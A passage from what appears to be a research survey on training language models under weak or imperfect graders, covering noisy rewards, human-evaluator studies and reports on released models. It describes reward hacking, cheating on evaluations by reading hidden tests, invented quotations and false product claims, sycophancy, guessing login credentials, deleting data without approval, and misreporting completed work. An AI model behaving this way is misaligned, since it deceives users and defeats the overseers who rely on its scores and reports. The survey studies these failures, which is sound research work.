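Experiments with artificial random errors suggest that policies can often tolerate many of them. In *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared training with selecting the highest-scoring answer, using a 1-billion-parameter model and a 10% flip rate. Selection lost 43% of its possible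 gain, while training lost nothing measurable, though there were only two noisy runs and one clean one. Training averages over many verdicts, whereas selection can pick an answer because of a single wrong verdict.

At the same rate, accepting wrong answers usually costs more than rejecting right ones. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) added each error separately when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, and averaged three runs over six benchmarks:

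| Added error | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects right answers | 48.2 | 47.8 |
| Accepts wrong answers | 47.6 | 46.8 |

The score without errors was 48.4. At a 10% error rate, false acceptances lowered it by 1.6 points and false rejections by 0.6, although J is 0.9 in both cases. One reason for the difference may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the policy is right 30% of the time, false rejections lower the acceptance rate to 27% and false acceptances raise it to 37%. The standard deviation is then 0.44 with false rejections and 0.48 with false acceptances, so false acceptances weaken the updates more. On tasks the policy usually gets right, false rejections have the larger standard deviation and weaken the updates more.

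A developer who can correct only one type of error has some reason to choose false acceptances, but false rejections are sometimes easier to fix. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) keeps a fast rule-based checker and has a small language model recheck the answers that the checker rejects. The survey describes a similar method that added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. But whenever the model overturns a rejection, it may be accepting a wrong answer, and the study did not report how often this happened. False rejections are also not always the milder error, since strict judges can teach a policy to refuse a whole category of questions.

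Real graders' errors on hard tasks are rarely random. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of computer-use agents on a difficult set in which 70% of the attempts had failed. Every judge lost 20 to 43 points of accuracy, and many became more lenient because the agents' closing messages claimed success. Some judges accepted almost every failure. Even the best recognized about 70% of successes and 70% of failures, which gives a J of 0.4. *Checking the Checkers* also cites a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. A grader that is right 60% of the time is well below both thresholds, although its J is still positive if its errors are balanced.

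Choosing which tasks to keep takes more than counting errors, however. Egashira and colleagues compared a grader that accepted numbers within a range on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them only on one side. The one-sided grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced a worse policy, apparently because it consistently favored overestimates or underestimates. A task group with a few errors in the same direction may be worse to train on than one with many errors in different directions.

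### Objections and replies

Selecting reliable tasks requires true labels, which weak supervision was meant to make unnecessary. The labeling need not take much work, because the developer needs to confirm the grader's accuracy only on tasks that people can check. If a sample of 200 verdicts contains four errors, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 5%. But the estimate covers only the tasks and answers in the sample. The 12 errors that remain in the opening example could all concern one category, and Yue and Vance needed only 12 verdicts about capitals to make a policy refuse most questions of that type. The developer therefore needs labels for each important category, and new labels as the policy's answers change.

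Small samples can also mislead a developer who is setting a threshold. Lee and colleagues used 100 labelled items to choose a threshold of 0.93 for Jev. Repeating the procedure for the next version would have lowered the threshold to 0.86 because of one or two items, so they kept 0.93.

Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge was very accurate on a fixed set of answers, but during training it gave nearly the same reward to every answer in a group. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge distinguished between answers better and produced the best policy. To choose tasks well, a developer would have to check whether the grader can tell apart several answers to the same task.

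A deeper objection is that the tasks a grader judges reliably may differ in kind from the rest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this argument about research tasks that lack a clear standard of success and that people struggle to evaluate. Writing also lacks a clear standard, but people can judge it well enough to train models on their feedback. Models' success at writing is therefore weak evidence that training on checkable tasks will carry over to research that people can't judge.

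The study of procedural tasks supports this distinction. Training on simple instances improved performance on harder ones, but it had almost no effect or hurt performance when the same procedure appeared in another representation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training on a single easy problem strengthened models' internal features for short calculations, while training on a medium one strengthened features for procedures such as expanding and solving equations. Training on a hard problem mostly strengthened features for wordy connecting phrases, so rewarding hard tasks directly does not guarantee that a model learns the missing skill.

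Developers can respond by making some of these tasks easier to judge reliably. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) replaced one overall verdict on a phone agent's work with a list of specific conditions, each tied to a screenshot, and had the judge assess every attempt five times. The trained agent's success rate rose from 72.5% to 77.4%. The report made both changes at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The method also works only if someone can define success in advance.

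The hardest objection to answer is that a policy may behave well only where the grader checks it. Two policies could give identical answers to easy tasks, while on hard ones one tries its best and the other writes whatever looks convincing. Both earn the same reward, because only the easy tasks are rewarded. More training on easy tasks can't break this tie, which is the same kind as the one between the two reporters in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A policy could learn to treat easy and hard tasks differently, as Yue and Vance's policies did with former and present-day states.

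Selective reward at least removes the incentive to deceive the grader on hard tasks. A policy that behaves badly on them must have picked up the tendency elsewhere, such as from pretraining, another stage of training or errors on the easy tasks. The developer can also pay for true labels on a random sample of hard tasks. If the policy gives deceptive answers on 5% of them, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Using these labels as rewards would also give the policy an incentive to do well on tasks it can't tell apart from the checked ones.

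It is unclear how many true labels that would take. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study that trained a policy on its own majority vote. True labels for 20% of problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a perfect grader had to replace the faulty one on every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the pattern that the faulty grader rewarded. Selective reward may need fewer checks, because between checks no faulty grader rewards bad answers to hard tasks.

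## Studies with human evaluators

This research is ultimately about human supervisors, but in almost all the experiments so far, a model or a program did the grading.

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that both people and the preference models used in RLHF sometimes favoured a convincingly written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken belief over a correct one. Training may or may not exploit this error in the grader. Wen and colleagues point out that in the part of that study involving people, the prompt told the model to deceive them. They wanted to know whether ordinary training makes a model misleading when nobody has asked it to be.

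### Two tasks and three rewards

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In QuALITY, a reading test, each question concerns a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or about 3,800 words. A policy based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, a policy based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

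Three automatic rewards stood in for human judgment during training:

- For QuALITY, a task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human verdicts on answers and their arguments.
- In a separate QuALITY run, a general reward model learned from 38,716 preferences that users of Chatbot Arena had expressed between two replies.
- For APPS, a program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

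The APPS reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The correlation between an evaluator's verdicts and the results of the full set of tests was lower, at 0.49.

After training, 35 experienced readers judged the QuALITY answers and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the original or the trained policy, and both earned more for correct verdicts. The readers had the passage but only three minutes, and most adults need about 15 minutes to read 3,800 words. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups were weak supervisors because they lacked time, not because the policies were more skilled. The QuALITY policy started at about 52% accuracy, hardly better than guessing.

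### Approval without accuracy

The policies' accuracy barely changed, but people's verdicts changed a lot:

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

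The abstract gives the increases in the false-positive rate for the first and last columns as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more of the wrong answers in both cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the rates only from questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increases.

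If accuracy stayed constant, the first two rows also show which verdicts changed. Approving one more wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving one more right answer raises approval and lowers errors, so half the sum of the changes in the two rates is the number of extra wrong answers approved. For APPS this is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14 in every 100 programs, which accounts for the whole rise in approval. For QuALITY with the general reward, it accounts for 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise. With the task-specific reward, evaluators approved about 11 more wrong answers in every 100 and about 5 fewer right ones, and ended up wrong more than half the time.

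Carelessness doesn't explain these results. The readers used their full three minutes whether they were judging the policy from before or after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting. With only ten programmers, the APPS result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

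Wen and colleagues also trained policies with the answer key as the reward. Accuracy then rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers more convincing.

### How the wrong answers changed

On QuALITY, the trained policy argued more convincingly for wrong answers. One question was about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals. The original policy defended the wrong option in general terms, saying that publishers would have more to invest. The trained policy defended the same option with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The original policy sometimes switched from one option to the other partway through its argument, which readers noticed at once.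 The trained policy kept to one side, and its reasoning errors were subtler. It also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so even a reader who checked them could be misled.

After training, incorrect programs passed more of the tests that evaluators wrote. The original policy's incorrect programs typically failed the first test, while some of the trained policy's passed all three to five. In one pair of incorrect programs, the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original policy's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed at least one of the evaluator's tests. The trained policy's code was also harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. It also had fewer errors where a program reads past the end of a list, which evaluators often checked for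 first.

The APPS result can be explained without anything like persuasion. Suppose an evaluator writes 2.4 independent simple tests and accepts any program that passes them all. Wrong programs would then pass each test 60% of the time at a false-positive rate of 29.6%, and 74% of the time at a rate of 47.9%. Training rewarded the policy for passing simple tests, so an increase of this size would be unsurprising even if the code had stayed just as readable.

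Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong answers from the policy's internal activity. They adapted a method that had detected flawed programs almost perfectly (AUC 0.993) in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. The method did little better than guessing on their own trained policy, perhaps because the deliberately trained model represented its programs as flawed, whereas a policy rewarded for passing two tests may not represent that its program is wrong.

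### A rerun with the whole passage

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) casts serious doubt on the QuALITY results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had meant to build on the earlier study, reran the QuALITY experiment with the general reward model and the original code. As in that study, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But about 98% of the trained policy's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. The released starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

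One possible reason is that the code cut the passages to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length, before giving them to the policy. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions. It judged that 88.6% of the cut passages in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set lacked the information needed to answer the question. GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full passages, so its judgment is reasonably credible. A policy that answered the remaining 12% or so perfectly and guessed on the rest would score 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 56%. The policy started at 52%, so it could gain about four points from reading the passages, apart from any gain from clues in the wording of the questions.

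The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but no part of the passage, so they could not detect invented quotations. They could score a wrong answer with a plausible argument as highly as a right one. The policy could therefore learn little except how to make better arguments.

On APPS, the code cut off roughly 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to check. The truncation was a milder fault than the one on QuALITY because most problem descriptions were complete and the two tests provided some information about correctness. The APPS result is therefore the stronger part of the original evidence.

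For their corrected QuALITY run, Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B for its longer context window. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The training curve shows accuracy rising from 36% to 70%, so the size of the gain depends on the starting measurement, but accuracy clearly improved by either measure.

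In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but removed the full passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. In their summary, they attribute the original exploitation entirely to the missing information, but this run suggests that the older model or its instructions also contributed. Their test for exploitation is also narrow, because a policy can exploit its grader without any fall in accuracy.

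The rerun covered one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain with the task-specific reward model or on APPS, partly because each full-passage run took eight A100 processors about three days. They also ran no human study, so they did not measure whether training had made the policy's wrong answers more convincing to people, and even a policy with 72% accuracy gives 28 wrong answers in every 100. They criticize the evidence but consider the general risk plausible, and say it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback.

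### The original authors' reply

The version of the critique posted in December 2025 includes a reply from the original team, who stand by their conclusion. They say that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because a person with little time cannot check a long article either, and that earlier research on debate also withheld the passage from its judges. They neither instructed the policy to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, the reward model's flaws also differed enough from real people's that the effect on people counts as unintended. They defend the shortened passages by saying that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts.

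The defence of the reward model is partly right, since scalable oversight is about graders that have less information than the policy. But the reward model was weaker than the human evaluators it stood in for, who could search the passage for three minutes. The judges in the earlier debate research also had a tool that verified quotations. The defence also doesn't justify cutting the policy's own input. A capable model under a weak supervisor should know things that its supervisor doesn't, but on most QuALITY questions neither the policy nor the reward model could know the answer.

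The two sides also disagree about what kind of study this was. The reply describes the work as a model organism, a system built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. The paper says it studies the effect "under a standard RLHF pipeline", in contrast to earlier work that used rewards designed to be hacked. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions the missing information. An appendix table does list the reward model's input without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's input, although the policy received part of it. A reader could easily have taken both entries for shorthand.

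### When only the policy can see the answer

The dispute depends on whether the policy can find the right answer and whether the grader can recognize it. For the most part, neither condition held in the original QuALITY runs, while both held in the corrected run, so we can't tell from comparing them how much each condition matters. The answer-key runs are closer to a mixed case, because the grader was perfect but the policy presumably still saw shortened passages. Accuracy improved in those runs.

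The most relevant case for scalable oversight is a policy that can find the right answer and a grader that cannot check it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with a shopping assistant. The assistant can easily tell the truth because it sees a table with the prices and features of three products. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can learn about the features only from the assistant and can't verify them before buying.

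During training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. This grader was much larger than the policies, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and was weak only because it lacked information. In one version, it gave its preference immediately after the conversations. In the other, it first learned how the purchase turned out, which Liang and colleagues call hindsight.

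The outcome score was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product did not meet the requirement. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8. With immediate feedback, the simulated customer's satisfaction rose steadily through training while the outcome score fell below zero. In one example, the trained policy generated a claim that two of the three products had 8K resolution, when none did. With hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and the outcome score rose.

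Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of policy on 200 people, half with each. The participants rated the assistant once before and once after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
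| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two assistants about equally. The difference of 0.05 in the first row is about a third of its standard error. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, ratings did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase turned out.

This is cleaner evidence than the QuALITY runs because the policy had access to the truth and training still made it less truthful. However, the human study compared only the two trained policies. Without a group that used the untrained model, it can't show how much immediate feedback increased people's mistakes or how much hindsight reduced them. The remedy also needs a source of outcomes that the policy's claims cannot influence. Anyone can check a television's resolution after delivery, but for a long proof or a research plan, establishing the outcome may be as hard as judging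 the answer.

### What satisfaction ratings favour

Other recent studies train no models and examine what kind of answer people's ratings would reward. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared a baseline GPT-5.4-mini, given no special instructions, with three versions instructed to have different personalities. One put accuracy above agreement, and the other two were sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer on TruthfulQA, the accuracy-first version answered 81.9% of the questions correctly, the baseline 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

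Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of the four versions, and 198 others each use one for feedback on emails they had written. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their ratings of the baseline and the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly. Training a model with these ratings as a reward would move it away from the most accurate version, but would not clearly make it more sycophantic than the baseline. However, each study had only about 50 people per version and could have missed small differences.

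The policy questions had no agreed answer and the emails were the participants' own work, so they were not failing to spot wrong answers. The versions differed in manner as well as accuracy, so participants may have disliked being contradicted rather than accuracy itself. A model that corrected people more tactfully might avoid the penalty.

Agreeing with a user reduces accuracy mainly when the user is wrong. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a more sycophantic assistant with a less sycophantic one. On questions that contained a misconception, an LLM judge rated the less sycophantic assistant as more accurate in 68% of cases and the more sycophantic one in 23%. On open-ended questions, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Ratings from users who are mostly right would therefore do little to tell apart a policy that answers accurately and one that agrees with the user.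 Naveed and Fain report that the user study found sycophantic help could keep people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task.

People's preferences may also be less firm than RLHF assumes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between pieces of text, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. This suggests that people often hold such preferences loosely and that asking them to confirm a choice is a poor check on it, though it doesn't show that the original choices were wrong. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models of up to 2 billion parameters. Halving the strength of the reward signal required corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels, so these models tolerated many errors. But their accuracy at picking the preferred answer in a pair hardly changed, so a developer who relied on that measure would not have noticed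 the damage.

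## Observations of released and frontier systems

User ratings have also misled OpenAI. In late April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version was too eager to please.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged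 impulsive actions.

Changes that are harmless one at a time can do this together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings average 0.5 for the candid reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If another change of the same size raises their share to 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

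OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, but none of the evaluations it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

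The A/B tests were not an independent check because they relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to the reward. A habit that won approval in training would tend to win it in the tests too.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". People who rate a reply as soon as they have read it can't know how its advice will turn out, much like the shoppers who rated their assistant before learning whether the product was suitable. In that sense the ratings came from a weak supervisor, although nobody measured the users' skill against the model's. Users had more time to judge the replies after the full rollout, and within two days OpenAI's monitoring, which included their feedback, had made the problem clear.

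Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophancy as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators instead of improving the responses. This is fair if the thumbs signal caused the change, but OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and its account doesn't compare the model with one trained without that signal. There was also no answer key, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate.

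OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and deciding that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction resembles the hindsight feedback that worked in the shopping study, but it is less reliable because a flattered user may stay satisfied for a long time.

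Later models still sometimes give in to users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that when users insist on something that contradicts the model's knowledge, the model agrees with them more often than two of Anthropic's other recent models do, but less often than the rest.

### Cheating when a program keeps the score

A model can't flatter a program that grades code, but it can exploit the program's other weaknesses. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates frontier models, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

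METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some attempts, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the problem. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software, and the estimate depended heavily on how it counted those attempts:

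| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. Three succeed honestly, three fail honestly and four involve cheating. The success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same attempts would therefore suggest a horizon below, at or above 16 hours, respectively. If success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, these differences in success rate correspond to large differences in the estimated horizon.

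None of the three estimates shows what Sol could do without cheating. Counting cheating as failure underestimates Sol if it could have solved some of those tasks properly, while counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it believes Sol's software and research skills are not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

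Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, so the treatment of cheating can change models' rankings as well as their scores. METR also warns that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

This is limited evidence about weak supervision. The cheating took place in an evaluation, where it could not affect the model's training, and the grader was a set of automatic checks rather than a less capable judge. METR's results show that a frontier model will exploit such checks, but not which rewards, if any, led to this behavior.

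A score can also rise through luck alone. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings, describes a model that kept measuring the same code to try to get a better result and wrote "same code, lucky measurement" in its notes. If the running time of identical code varies with a standard deviation of 5%, the fastest of nine runs will be about 7% faster than average. This is best-of-n selection among identical answers, so all of the apparent improvement is measurement error.

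OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares Sol with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, by having both models continue the same records of real use. In ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But in coding work inside OpenAI, it more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval. OpenAI also observed Sol cheating on tasks and fabricating research results.

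OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence is partly responsible and says the absolute rates remain low. Because both models continued the same records, differences between the tasks can't explain the results. But the models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one reward.

### How often cheating pays during training

Anthropic has published rates from training itself, where cheating can earn reward. They appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Automated classifiers screened the training episodes of this model and of every model released since Claude Opus 4.6:

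| Share of episodes | Earlier models | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating that earned reward | 0.12–0.44% | about 0.06% |
| Attempted cheating, recent models only | up to about 28% | about 20% |
| False reports about its own work | 0.16–0.59% | 0.18% |

The rows cover different sets of tasks, so dividing one by another gives only a rough ratio, but most attempts clearly earned nothing. The two oldest models had the highest rates of false reports, 0.59% and 0.46%, and no later model exceeded 0.30%.

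The rate of rewarded cheating for Mythos 5.1 also stayed roughly constant throughout training. It should have risen if the policy had increasingly exploited its graders in this way. But even a low rate can matter at this scale, since 0.06% of a million episodes is 600 episodes of rewarded cheating.

The lower rate for Mythos 5.1 could mean that the training tasks had fewer loopholes, that the model exploited them less, or that the classifier missed more cases. The classifier used Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and checkers tend to catch fewer of a stronger model's errors. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing covert side tasks undetected. METR raises a similar concern about OpenAI's models. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and it might worry more about a later model that appeared to misbehave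 much less, because it could have learned to evade detection.

Anthropic also measured how often the model mentions a grader when the prompt doesn't. At the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 did this in most of its long coding episodes, and the rate changed little during training. The "human simulator" described by Christiano and colleagues likewise depends on a model of whoever judges the answers. But Anthropic believes that most of the mentions it measured involved no exploitation of the grader.

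### Flaws in the training tasks

Some of Anthropic's training tasks rewarded misbehaviour. In these tasks, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface and sometimes met a login screen without the credentials it needed. It received more reward for trying to get in anyway. An audit found that around half of the computer-use environments either encouraged hacking or contained loopholes the model could exploit, and Anthropic removed them from future training runs until it could improve them. On new computer tasks designed to test for reward hacking, Mythos 5.1 did it about 15% of the time.

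Anthropic had checked its environments for loopholes before training, but with older, less capable models that could not find some of them. A capability gap can therefore matter even when the grader is a program, because a weaker tester may never produce the behaviour that the grader wrongly rewards. The grader then looks sound until a stronger policy trains on it. Anthropic has since found that weaker models discover more of the loopholes when they have much more computation and suitable prompts, so the gap can be partly overcome.

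But the capability gap doesn't explain every failure. When Anthropic tested its production models on new tasks with login screens, all of them tried to guess credentials in every attempt. A somewhat weaker model could probably have revealed this problem. Anthropic admits that it did not recheck older environments after improving its checks. Mythos 5.1 had trained on some of the faulty tasks, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the other models had, so the comparison can't show whether training caused the guessing or only failed to remove it.

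A reward can also fail to penalize bad reasoning. Before releasing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used automated tools to summarize roughly 1.5 million training episodes. The clearest problem was that the model sometimes gave confident answers that its reasoning didn't support. In its reasoning on one visual puzzle, the model guessed B because the problem looked familiar, but it then gave the user a geometric explanation that it had not worked out. If a grader checks only the letter, an admitted guess and an invented explanation get the same reward, so training doesn't encourage the model to admit that it is guessing.

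### Do released models surpass their raters?

Released models may also have become better than the people who rated their answers, but this is hard to establish from developers' documents. Anthropic states that crowd workers help improve its models by choosing between responses, among other tasks, and OpenAI has used ratings from ChatGPT users. Neither company's description of this work includes the raters' accuracy, which is the least a comparison with the model would require.

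Even if a model were clearly more accurate than its raters, it might not have learned that accuracy from their ratings, because OpenAI also rewards correctness and the model may already have relevant knowledge from pretraining. To measure the raters' contribution, a developer would have to train another copy of the model the same way without their ratings, then test both copies against true answers.

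Benchmark graders also have biases, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model has learned the intended task. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, longer answers have more chances to meet the rubric criteria. GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1, but GPT-5.1's answers were 45% longer. OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This adjustment lowers GPT-5.1's score to 50.9 and GPT-5's to 57.7, putting GPT-5 ahead.

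GPT-5.6 Sol's adjusted score on HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for clinicians' questions, was 8.7 points higher than GPT-5.5's. Its answers were also shorter, so length doesn't explain the improvement. But this comparison with an earlier model doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol outperforms the people who helped train it.
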